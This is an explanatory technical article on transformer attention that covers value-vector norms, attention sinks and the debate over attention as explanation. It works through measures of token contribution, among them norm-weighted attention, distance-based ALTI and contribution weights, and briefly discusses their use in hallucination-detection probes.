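# Value-vector norms and attention sinks: what attention maps show, what they omit, and how they are used to detect hallucinations

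## What an attention head computes

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Attention is the part of a layer that updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. Each layer runs several attention units, called heads, side by side. For every token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw on. The table of these weights for one text is the head's attention map.

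An attention map shows how much weight an attention head gives each token, but it omits the token's value vector, which that weight multiplies. This omission is a problem for two uses of the maps. Because the maps are easy to extract and draw, researchers have often read them as a record of which words a model used. Some now also feed them to classifiers that try to detect hallucinations, the fluent but false or unsupported statements that language models produce. The omission matters most at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive large weights from almost everywhere in a text and usually have very short value vectors.

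### From hidden states to the head output

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Most current language models keep only its decoder, which works from left to right and predicts the next token. A token's vector can contain information only from that token and earlier ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate why information from earlier tokens is needed with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The pronoun could refer to the chicken (if the sentence continues "was too tired") or to the road (if it continues "was too wide"), so a useful vector for "it" has to contain information from both.

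Write $r_i$ for the hidden state of token $i$, the full vector of $d$ numbers that represents the token when it leaves one layer and enters the next. Modern models first rescale this vector to a standard size, a step known as layer normalisation, and the head reads the rescaled copy, $x_i$. The head has four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, whose entries training has fixed. The first three turn each $x$ into three shorter vectors of $d_h$ numbers each:

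$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The query $q_i$ represents token $i$ as the token the layer is updating. The key $k_j$ represents token $j$ when it is compared with the query, and the value vector $v_j$ is the information token $j$ supplies. In the original transformer, $d$ was 512 and $d_h$ was 64, with eight heads in each layer. Some models, such as BERT, also add a constant vector (a bias) to each of the three products; recent models such as Llama mostly do not.

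Next the head compares the query with each available key. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products (the dot product) and divides by a constant:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The division keeps the scores within a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of $q$ and $k$ behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, so vectors with more entries produce more extreme scores. They suspected that extreme scores push the next step into a region where training gets almost no signal. Many later models also make the score depend on the distance between the two tokens, for example by rotating $q$ and $k$ before taking their dot product. This changes $s_{ij}$ but not the value vectors.

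A function named softmax then converts the scores of one query into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Every attention weight is above 0, and the weights for one query sum to 1. A head must therefore distribute a total weight of 1 among the tokens, even if no earlier token is relevant.

With the weights in hand, the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The sum is the head output at position $i$:

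$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

This vector still has only $d_h$ entries. The output matrix $W_O$ brings it back to the full length $d$. Because multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then summing, the head might as well have applied $W_O$ to every value vector first, a rearrangement on which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, built their analysis:

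$$o_i W_O = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} u_j, \qquad u_j = v_j W_O$$

Here $u_j$ is the projected value vector of token $j$. The head's output at position $i$ is the sum of one term per token, and each term is the weight $a_{ij}$ times the vector $u_j$.

A small invented case makes this concrete. Suppose the third token of a text has scores of 2, 0 and 1 with the first, second and third tokens. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. Let the value vectors have just two entries: $v_1 = (0.3, 0.4)$, $v_2 = (3, 4)$ and $v_3 = (4, -3)$. The head output is then

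$$0.665\,(0.3, 0.4) + 0.090\,(3, 4) + 0.245\,(4, -3) \approx (1.45, -0.11)$$

and, for simplicity, let $W_O$ leave it unchanged.

The layer adds the result to $r_i$, together with the results of its other heads. Vaswani and colleagues described this step differently: they joined the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplied the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that cutting the large matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result, so that each head makes its own separate addition:

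$$r_i \;\leftarrow\; r_i + \sum_{h} o_i^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

The superscript $h$ numbers the heads within a layer, and a second superscript $l$ gives the layer number where it matters. After attention, a feed-forward network processes each token separately and adds its output to the same vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (its initial vector), and every layer adds to it. Attention is the only one of these steps that carries information from one token's stream to another's. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's stream into probabilities for the next token.

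### The attention map

Put the weight $a_{ij}$ into row $i$ and column $j$ of a square table and the result is the attention map of the head. For the three-token text above it might look like this, with an invented second row:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.700 & 0.300 & 0 \\ 0.665 & 0.090 & 0.245 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is lower-triangular, meaning that every cell above the diagonal is zero, because those cells would hold the weights that tokens give to later tokens. In practice, the software computes all the scores at once and sets those for later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into 0. Each row sums to 1, and the first row is a 1 followed by zeros, since the first token can attend only to itself. The columns have no fixed sum, so one column can hold most of the weight in the map while another stays nearly empty.

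Each head produces one map per text. BERT-base, an older model that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for a single passage. Each token in BERT can attend to tokens before and after it, so the maps fill the whole square, though each row still sums to 1.

Software for viewing attention usually shows only this matrix, not the value vectors or the output matrix. It draws the matrix as a grid in which darker cells stand for larger weights.

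To describe what is missing, two measures of vectors are enough. The norm of a vector is its length in the ordinary (Euclidean) sense, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$\lVert v \rVert = \sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_n^2}$$

(The subscripts here number the entries of one vector, not tokens.) The cosine between two vectors compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

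$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the invented case, the three value vectors have norms of 0.5, 5 and 5. The cosine is 1 between the first and second vectors and 0 between the second and third. Multiplying a vector by a positive weight multiplies its norm by that weight and leaves its direction unchanged. Multiplying by $W_O$ may change both the norm and the direction, so a value vector and its projected form can have different norms.

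### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They averaged the attention scores of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. In the two lowest layers the recent tokens scored highest, but in all the layers above them the heads attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. On a map this appears as a dark vertical stripe down the left edge, like the first column of the small matrix above. Xiao and colleagues attribute the stripe to softmax, because excess weight must still go somewhere and the first token is available to every later one. When a Llama-2-13B model could draw only on the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the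 latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content mattered little. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B the first token's key is unusually short, and its high scores come from its high cosine similarity with the queries. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists sinks at separator marks in BERT and at patches of plain background in image models. It reserves the term for tokens that receive a large share of attention but carry little information.

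### Hallucinations and the classifiers that look for them

The word "hallucination" has two meanings. It can mean a fluent but false statement, such as a wrong birth year in answer to a trivia question, which a checker has to compare with the facts. It can also mean a statement that the given context does not support. In this second sense, a city named in a summary but not in the article is a hallucination even if it is correct, while an error repeated from the article is not.

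A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal quantities as input. Researchers train the probe on examples with labels such as "correct" or "hallucinated", without changing the language model. A common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a probe on numbers derived from attention maps.

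Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect ranking. ROC-AUC measures only the ranking, so even a high value doesn't determine where to set the alarm threshold or how many false alarms will result.

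### When a weight is evidence that a token mattered

A token with a larger attention weight does not always contribute more to the head's output, although attention maps are usually read as if it did. Anyone who reads a map or builds a probe on one therefore cannot conclude from a dark cell alone that the token in that column mattered. In the invented example, the first token has two thirds of the weight, but its term in the sum has a norm of only about 0.33. The second token has a weight of 0.090, but its term has a norm of 0.45, and the third token's term has a norm of 1.22.

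We also have to define "mattered" before we can test it. One way is to measure how much of a head's output came from the token, which requires the value vectors as well as the attention map. Another is to delete the token and see whether the model's prediction changes, a test that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The two tests can disagree, most obviously for sinks. Deleting a sink removes a large term from the softmax denominator, which raises the weights of all the remaining tokens, so the model's predictions may get much worse even if the sink's own value vector added almost nothing to the output.

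## What an attention map leaves out

A dark cell can mislead because it shows only the attention weight, which is one of several quantities that determine what a token adds to the model. An attention map leaves out, in order of computation, the length and direction of the value vectors, the output matrix, the other heads in the layer, the residual connection (which adds the heads' outputs to the token's existing vector) with its normalisation, and the feed-forward network.

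### From the value vectors to the feed-forward network

The length of the value vectors can by itself reverse the reading of a map. Let a head attend to two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and let each value vector have a single entry, so that it is an ordinary number. If the values are 0.1 and 10, the head output is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09$$

and the second token supplies 1.00 of the 1.09, or 92%. If both values are 1, the output is 1 and the second token supplies a tenth of it. The map is the same in both cases, because softmax computes the weights from queries and keys alone. No rule that takes only the map as input can recover the two shares.

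Real value vectors differ less than this. In BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the norms of a head's projected value vectors had a standard deviation of 22% of their mean, averaged over the heads. More common words also tended to have smaller norms. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) and its average norm was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its average attention weight. BERT's attention therefore reduces the contribution of common words, but attention maps barely show this.

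Direction matters because terms can cancel. With the same weights of 0.9 and 0.1, values of 1 and −9 give 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so both tokens supply large terms and the head adds nothing. For longer vectors the cancellation is usually partial:

$$\lVert a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 \rVert^2 = a_1^2 \lVert u_1 \rVert^2 + a_2^2 \lVert u_2 \rVert^2 + 2 a_1 a_2 \,(u_1 \cdot u_2)$$

The last term is negative when the two vectors point in broadly opposite directions. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) treats the attention weight as only a token's "selection strength" and proposes a measure that combines it with norm and direction.

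The output matrix $W_O$ can stretch some value vectors more than others. Suppose two value vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and $W_O$ keeps the first entry and multiplies the second by 0.1. The projected vectors are then (3, 0) and (0, 0.3), so one is ten times as long as the other even though the value vectors had equal norms. This difference can't be seen from the attention map and the value norms.

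A map also doesn't show how much its head adds compared with the other heads. Each row sums to 1 whether the head's output has a norm of 0.1 or 10, so two heads with identical maps can affect the layer very differently. Their outputs can also cancel each other. Averaging a layer's maps hides these differences because it weights every head equally.

If the token's existing vector is much longer than the combined output of the heads, adding that output hardly changes it. The feed-forward network, which comes last, is non-linear, so the effect of one token's term can depend on another's. For example, a unit might output the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. If two tokens each contribute 0.6, the unit outputs 0.2, but with either token alone it outputs 0. There is no single correct way to divide the 0.2 between them.

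### Different maps with the same head output

The scalar example shows that heads with the same attention map can produce different outputs. It is also possible for different maps to produce the same output. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and they prove that the weights are not identifiable when the text is long enough.

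If three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The two sets of weights differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1). Adding any multiple of this vector leaves the sum of the weights unchanged, because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the output unchanged, because 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The new weights are valid as long as none is negative.

For the general case, let $U$ be the matrix whose rows are the projected value vectors of the $n$ tokens, and let $a$ be one row of the map, so that the head's projected output is $aU$. Changing the weights by $z$ leaves the output alone whenever $zU = 0$, since

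$$(a + z)U = aU + zU = aU$$

The vectors $z$ with this property form the left null space of $U$, which has $n - \operatorname{rank}(U)$ dimensions. The rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed $d_h$ because every projected value vector comes from a value vector with only $d_h$ entries. For a text with more than $d_h$ tokens, the null space therefore has at least $n - d_h$ dimensions.

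The new weights must also be possible outputs of softmax, so they have to be positive and sum to 1. To keep the sum at 1, the entries of $z$ must sum to 0. This can remove one dimension from the space of possible $z$, which raises the requirement to more than $d_h + 1$ tokens. The original softmax weights are all above 0, so the new weights stay positive if the multiple of $z$ is small enough. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so the proof covers every passage of 66 tokens or more. In a left-to-right model with heads of the same size, it covers each row from the 66th onwards.

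Brunner and colleagues note that when a row puts almost all its weight on one token, there may be little room to change the weights without changing the output. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on the values 1, 2 and 3, the first weight can range only from 0.97 to 0.985 before another weight reaches 0. But if the 0.98 falls on the middle token, whose value is the average of the other two, that weight can drop almost to 0 without changing the output. Either case can occur when a row is concentrated on a sink.

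As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts from each row the part that lies in the null space. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, its correlation with the ordinary weights fell as the passages grew longer. Ordinary attention to BERT's separator tokens peaks in the middle layers, but this peak disappeared in effective attention. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) repeated the comparison on several language-understanding tasks and found that effective attention ignored separators and punctuation, but not the classification token at the start of the text, and brought out features relevant to the task.

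Effective attention is related to value norms but does not measure them. If a token's projected value vector is zero, changing the token's attention weight has no effect on the output, and its effective attention is zero too. If the vector is very short but not zero, the token's effective attention depends on the length of the text. In a passage of fewer than 64 tokens, BERT's null space is normally empty, so a token with a tiny value vector keeps its full attention weight.

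In one of the two main replies to the proof, *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues object that it lets the weights vary freely, whereas a head has to produce them from queries and keys. With keys of 64 entries, the matrix of scores has a rank of at most 64. They trained a small transformer on film reviews, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative maps for each by Brunner and colleagues' method. They then calculated the scores each map would require. Every score matrix had full rank, so the head could not have produced any of these maps. This weakens but does not refute the claim that real heads have endless alternatives, because Bhardwaj and colleagues changed each row at random, which makes a high rank very likely. They still consider attention weights prone to be non-unique. Their solution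 was to lengthen the value vectors to 512 entries, which kept the null space empty up to about 380 tokens.

The rows of effective attention need not sum to 1 and can contain negative weights, which makes them hard to read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes an alternative, "efficient attention", which removes only changes that sum to 0, so its rows do sum to 1. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention never contains a negative weight, but the three-token example contradicts this. For weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 on the values 1, 2 and 3, their projection gives about 0.818, 0.333 and −0.152.

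A recorded map is still accurate, since the software reads out the weights that the head used. But the proof means we cannot infer from the map that only this pattern could have produced the head's output.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had already questioned that inference by experiment. They trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models were BiLSTMs rather than transformers. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, and theirs had a single attention layer just before the output.

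"Attention is not Explanation" counts attention weights as an explanation only if they are faithful, meaning that they show why the model made its prediction. Faithful weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

For the first test they compared the weights with gradients (how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input) and with the effect of deleting each word. Agreement was modest, as measured by average rank correlation, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. On film reviews the correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was between 0.05 and 0.14. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose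 to about 0.65 on both tasks. They suspected that the recurrent network had lowered the agreement, because its vector for one word can contain information about all the others. Transformers raise the same difficulty. Brunner and colleagues point out that attention connects vectors that already mix several words, although the maps label each vector with one word.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept a classifier's prediction within 0.01 of its original value, and they often found them. In one negative film review, the original weights concentrated on the word "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", with practically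 the same prediction. One exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Its positive predictions depended on a few telling words, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients and deletion convincing but objected to the second test. They disputed the conclusion that attention cannot explain a prediction if different weights would have given the same one. They also noted that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, so the alternatives may not all come from any one model that could be trained. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), their experiments showed that adversarial weights perform less reliably than learned ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations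 from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training whole models to reach the same predictions with different attention worked for classification but not for question answering or sentence inference.

Part of the disagreement is about whether an explanation must be exclusive. Jain and Wallace assume in their second test that it must. If attending to "was" gives the same result, they reason, the model cannot have decided as it did because it attended to "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter reject that requirement, so a map could still be one sufficient explanation among several. Jain and Wallace accept that some readers may find this position reasonable. Naim and Asher give the example of a review with several favourable passages, any one of which would justify the verdict. They also separate faithfulness, which concerns what caused the prediction, from plausibility, which concerns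 whether people find the explanation acceptable. Almost anyone would find a map that highlights "waste" in a bad review plausible, even if attending to that word did not cause the prediction.

Jain and Wallace's results are a reason for caution about attention maps in transformers, but they don't measure how misleading those maps are. Their models had one attention layer feeding directly into the output, whereas a transformer has many heads in many layers, each followed by the other steps that the maps leave out.

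### Adding the residual connection and normalisation

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measures the effect of two of these steps in BERT and its relative RoBERTa, which learn by filling in blanked-out words. Each layer in these models adds the attention output to the token's existing vector and then normalises the sum.

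Normalisation looks like an obstacle to dividing the result among tokens, but the division is exact. If $y$ is the sum of several vectors $y_j$, then

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of $y$'s entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and all the terms share the single number $s(y)$, so each term can be centered and scaled separately.

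They then split the terms for each token into two groups. The first holds what came from other tokens through attention. The second holds what the token kept of itself, through the residual connection and attention to its own position. They summed the terms in each group and took the norm of each sum. The mixing ratio is the first norm divided by the total of the two norms, and it measures the share that comes from context. The averages below are for 992 Wikipedia passages.

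| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and projected value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights only, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, projected value vectors and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Weights, projected value vectors, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

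When the whole attention block is included, less than a fifth of a token's new vector comes from other tokens, whereas the maps alone suggest that nearly all of it does. The largest drop comes from the residual connection, which carries a much longer vector than the heads produce. Kobayashi and colleagues say the head outputs are so short because the value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors in the larger models, and because much of the attention goes to tokens with short projected value vectors. The small contribution from other tokens could also explain why earlier studies could replace many learned attention patterns with uniform ones with almost no loss in performance.

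The 18.8% figure applies to a single attention block. The vector that a token keeps already contains context from the layers below, so the share of context in the final vector can be much larger. The figure is also specific to this kind of model. Most words in the test passages were not blanked out, and BERT only had to reproduce them. For the blanked-out positions, where it needed the context, the ratio in the middle and upper layers was 19 to 30%, compared with 15 to 20% overall. A model that predicts the next word might therefore mix in more context. The analysis did not cover the feed-forward networks.

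### What a map does show

An attention map still shows exactly which positions a head draws on and in what proportions. The norm of a token's term is $a_{ij}\lVert u_j \rVert$, so a token with a weight of 0.001 adds very little unless its projected value vector is exceptionally long. A large weight is less informative, because the vector may be close to zero. When Cunningham and Cirone removed non-sink tokens from four language models, raw attention weights were the worst of four measures at predicting which removals would do the most harm.

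A map also shows how concentrated the routing is. One measure of this is the entropy of a row:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

The entropy of a row of attention weights approaches 0 as one token takes all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln i$, when all $i$ tokens share the weight equally. A row with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, out of a possible 0.69, whatever the value vectors are. Detectors that use only attention maps depend on this kind of information, which can be useful without explaining any answer, as long as it differs between correct and hallucinated answers. But if a row has 0.95 of its weight on the first token, you can't tell from the map alone whether the head added almost nothing at that row's position. That depends on the length of the first token's projected value vector and on what the head drew from the other tokens with the remaining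 0.05.

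## Measuring how much a token contributes

Researchers have proposed several measures that combine the attention weight with quantities the map leaves out. They differ in how much of the head's computation they cover, and therefore in the data they require. One invented head is enough to compare them. It attends to three tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their projected value vectors are (−0.2, 0.1), (2, 0) and (1, 2). The head adds up three terms:

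$$(-0.14,\ 0.07) + (0.4,\ 0) + (0.1,\ 0.2) = (0.36,\ 0.27)$$

The output has a norm of 0.45. Token 1 resembles an attention sink because it has most of the weight and a very short value vector.

The simplest measure is the attention weight, which requires only the map and gives the three tokens 70%, 20% and 10%. These shares would be right if all the projected value vectors had the same length and pointed in the direction of the output. Cunningham and Cirone found that neither condition holds in Llama-3.1-8B. Tokens with the same attention weight had vectors that differed widely in length and direction, particularly at weights below 0.2.

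### Norm-weighted attention

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 to measure the length of each term instead of its weight:

$$\lVert a_{ij} u_j \rVert = a_{ij} \lVert u_j \rVert$$

This norm-weighted attention requires the value vectors and the output matrix as well as the map. In the example, the three terms have norms of 0.157, 0.400 and 0.224, or 20%, 51% and 29% of their total, so token 1 drops from first place to last. To combine the heads of a layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add up a token's terms from all heads before taking the norm, so that terms that cancel between heads do not count twice.

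The measure was tested on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages. Each passage had two consecutive paragraphs, with a classification token, [CLS], at the start and a separator, [SEP], after each paragraph. Projected value norms varied by 22% on average, but the amount of variation differed greatly between heads. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

The norms also varied systematically with the weights. For each kind of token, Kobayashi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the attention weight and the norm of the projected value vector:

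| Token | Rank correlation of weight and norm |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

The more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be, so the two factors largely cancelled out. For ordinary words, attention and vector length were almost unrelated. These results supported an earlier hypothesis by Clark and colleagues that BERT attends to [SEP] as a "no-op", a way for a head to add almost nothing when no other token is relevant. They had inferred this from the attention weights and from evidence that changing the weights on [SEP] hardly affected BERT's predictions.

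Excluding special tokens and punctuation lowered the correlation between a word's frequency rank and its average norm only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.69. It raised the corresponding correlation for attention weights from 0.06 to 0.28, so the weights do reduce the contribution of common words somewhat, though much less than the norms do.

In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to guess which German word each English word translated. They chose the German word with either the largest attention weight or the largest norm-weighted attention, and compared the guesses with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the alignment error rate (lower is better) was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with norm-weighted attention, averaged over five training runs. Two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, scored 28.4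 and 21.0 respectively. The weights did worse mainly because the model attended heavily to the end-of-sentence token, whose vector was short.

Kobayashi and colleagues got these scores by reading the attention at the step where the English word entered the model. When they read it one step earlier, while the model was producing the word, the best layer scored 47.7 with weights and 41.4 with norms. Norms were better in both cases, but reading the attention at the earlier step worsened the scores by far more than using norms improved them. The experiment measures agreement with human judgement, so it doesn't show that the model relied on the words with the largest norms.

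BERT's exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) plotted attention weights against value norms for two sizes of GPT-2, a left-to-right model. They found that many tokens received little attention but had very long value vectors. They point out that a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 produces a term of length 2, twice as long as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. They also trained a GPT-2 model that rescaled every value vector to length 1, and it performed virtually the same in training as an ordinary one. Models may therefore use differences in value norms when they are available without needing them.

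More recent models show a simpler pattern. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) examined five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Within a single head, the value norms of ordinary tokens were nearly constant, while the first token's was several times smaller. Multiplying attention weights by value norms in such a head mostly lowers the sink and leaves the order of the other tokens almost unchanged.

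Even so, the sink can have the largest product of weight and value norm. If its weight is 0.9 and its value vector is a fifth of the usual length, its product is 0.18, while a token with a vector of the usual length can reach at most 0.1. Mudarisov and colleagues recorded which token had the largest product at each position, using unprojected value norms. It was most often the first token in about 60% of the heads of Llama-3.2-1B and about half of those of Gemma-7B. In about 70% of the heads of Llama-2-7B, it was most often a token other than the first or the current one.

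Norm-weighted attention ignores direction. In the invented example, the three terms' norms add up to 0.78, but the output's norm is only 0.45 because the terms point in different directions. Token 1's term points partly against the output, yet it still gets a positive share of 20%. Opposing terms are also common in real models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found that the cosines between projected value vectors and the layer's output were centred close to zero, with a mean of about 0.012.

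### Distance from the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, included direction by measuring how close each token's term lies to the output. Their calculation covers the whole attention block. Let $y_i$ be the block's output at position $i$, after the residual connection and normalisation, and let $t_{ij}$ be the part of it that comes from token $j$ through all heads. The distance between them is

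$$d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - t_{ij} \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ferrando and colleagues then convert distances into shares, and any term that is at least as far from the output as the zero vector gets nothing:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ik})}$$

They gave two reasons for preferring this to the Euclidean norm. First, the terms $t_{ij}$ point in many different directions, especially in the first layers, so their lengths alone leave out a lot of information. Second, in some models a few entries of the vectors are far larger than the rest. These entries can dominate the Euclidean norm because it squares every entry, but they have less effect on a sum of absolute values.

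If we ignore the residual connection and normalisation, the invented head's output has an absolute sum of 0.63, and the distances for tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 0.70, 0.31 and 0.33. Their shares are now 0%, 52% and 48%.

Ferrando and colleagues multiplied the resulting matrices across layers to trace a prediction back to the input words, a method they call ALTI. To test it, they removed the words it ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell (comprehensiveness). They also kept only those words and checked whether the prediction held (sufficiency). In BERT and two related models, on sentiment classification and subject–verb agreement, ALTI did better than gradient-based methods in every combination they tried. The margin was small on short sentences but clear on long reviews. These results support ALTI as a whole but don't isolate the benefit of using distances.

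The measure fails when one term is longer than the output because another cancels part of it. If a head adds 2 and −1, the output is 1 and the distances are 1 and 2. Both terms then get zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. Cunningham and Cirone object more generally that a distance cannot distinguish a term that reinforces the output from one that opposes it, and that the distances do not add up to anything meaningful. Their objection holds for the shares in one respect, because a term that opposes the output and a term of length zero both get 0%. But they use the unweighted vector $u_j$ in the distance, and Ferrando and colleagues include the attention weight. The difference matters in the three-token example, where the unweighted distances are 0.73, 1.91 and 2.37 and would make token 1 the largest contributor.

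### Contribution weights

The measure that Cunningham and Cirone propose, the contribution weight, is the signed share of the output that a token supplies along the output's own direction. For a single head with projected output $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} u_j$ (the projection is included in $o_i$ from here on), it is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (a_{ij} u_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2}$$

The contribution weights at one position sum to 1, because the terms $a_{ij} u_j$ sum to $o_i$ and $o_i \cdot o_i = \lVert o_i \rVert^2$. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative or greater than 1. A negative weight means the token's term opposes the output, and a weight of 0 means the term is perpendicular to the output.

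In the example, $\lVert o_i \rVert^2$ is 0.2025. The dot products of the three terms with the output are −0.0315, 0.144 and 0.09, and dividing each by $\lVert o_i \rVert^2$ gives contribution weights of −16%, 71% and 44%. Token 1 has 70% of the attention, but the output would be longer without it.

Rewriting the dot product with a cosine splits the contribution weight into three factors:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert u_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(o_i, u_j)$$

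The middle factor is the relative norm, the length of the projected value vector compared with that of the output. For the invented head the factors are:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Relative norm | 0.50 | 4.44 | 4.97 |
| Cosine with the output | −0.45 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Contribution weight | −0.16 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The four measures give these shares for the same head:

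| Measure | Data required | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Map | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Norm-weighted attention | Map and projected value vectors | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Distance from the output | Map and projected value vectors; in the original also the residual connection and normalisation | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| Contribution weight | Map and projected value vectors | −16% | 71% | 44% |

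Contribution weights are unstable when a head's output is close to zero. If two tokens contribute 1 and −0.9, the output is 0.1 and their contribution weights are 1,000% and −900%. These weights are correct, but the output they divide up is too small to matter much. This can happen when a head performs a no-op.

For this reason it makes a difference which output the terms are compared with. The formula above uses the output of one head. Cunningham and Cirone also define a version for all heads, which compares each term with the combined output of the layer's attention heads, $\bar{o}_i = \sum_h o_i^{(h)}$:

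$$\hat{c}_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{\bar{o}_i \cdot (a_{ij}^{(h)} u_j^{(h)})}{\lVert \bar{o}_i \rVert^2}$$

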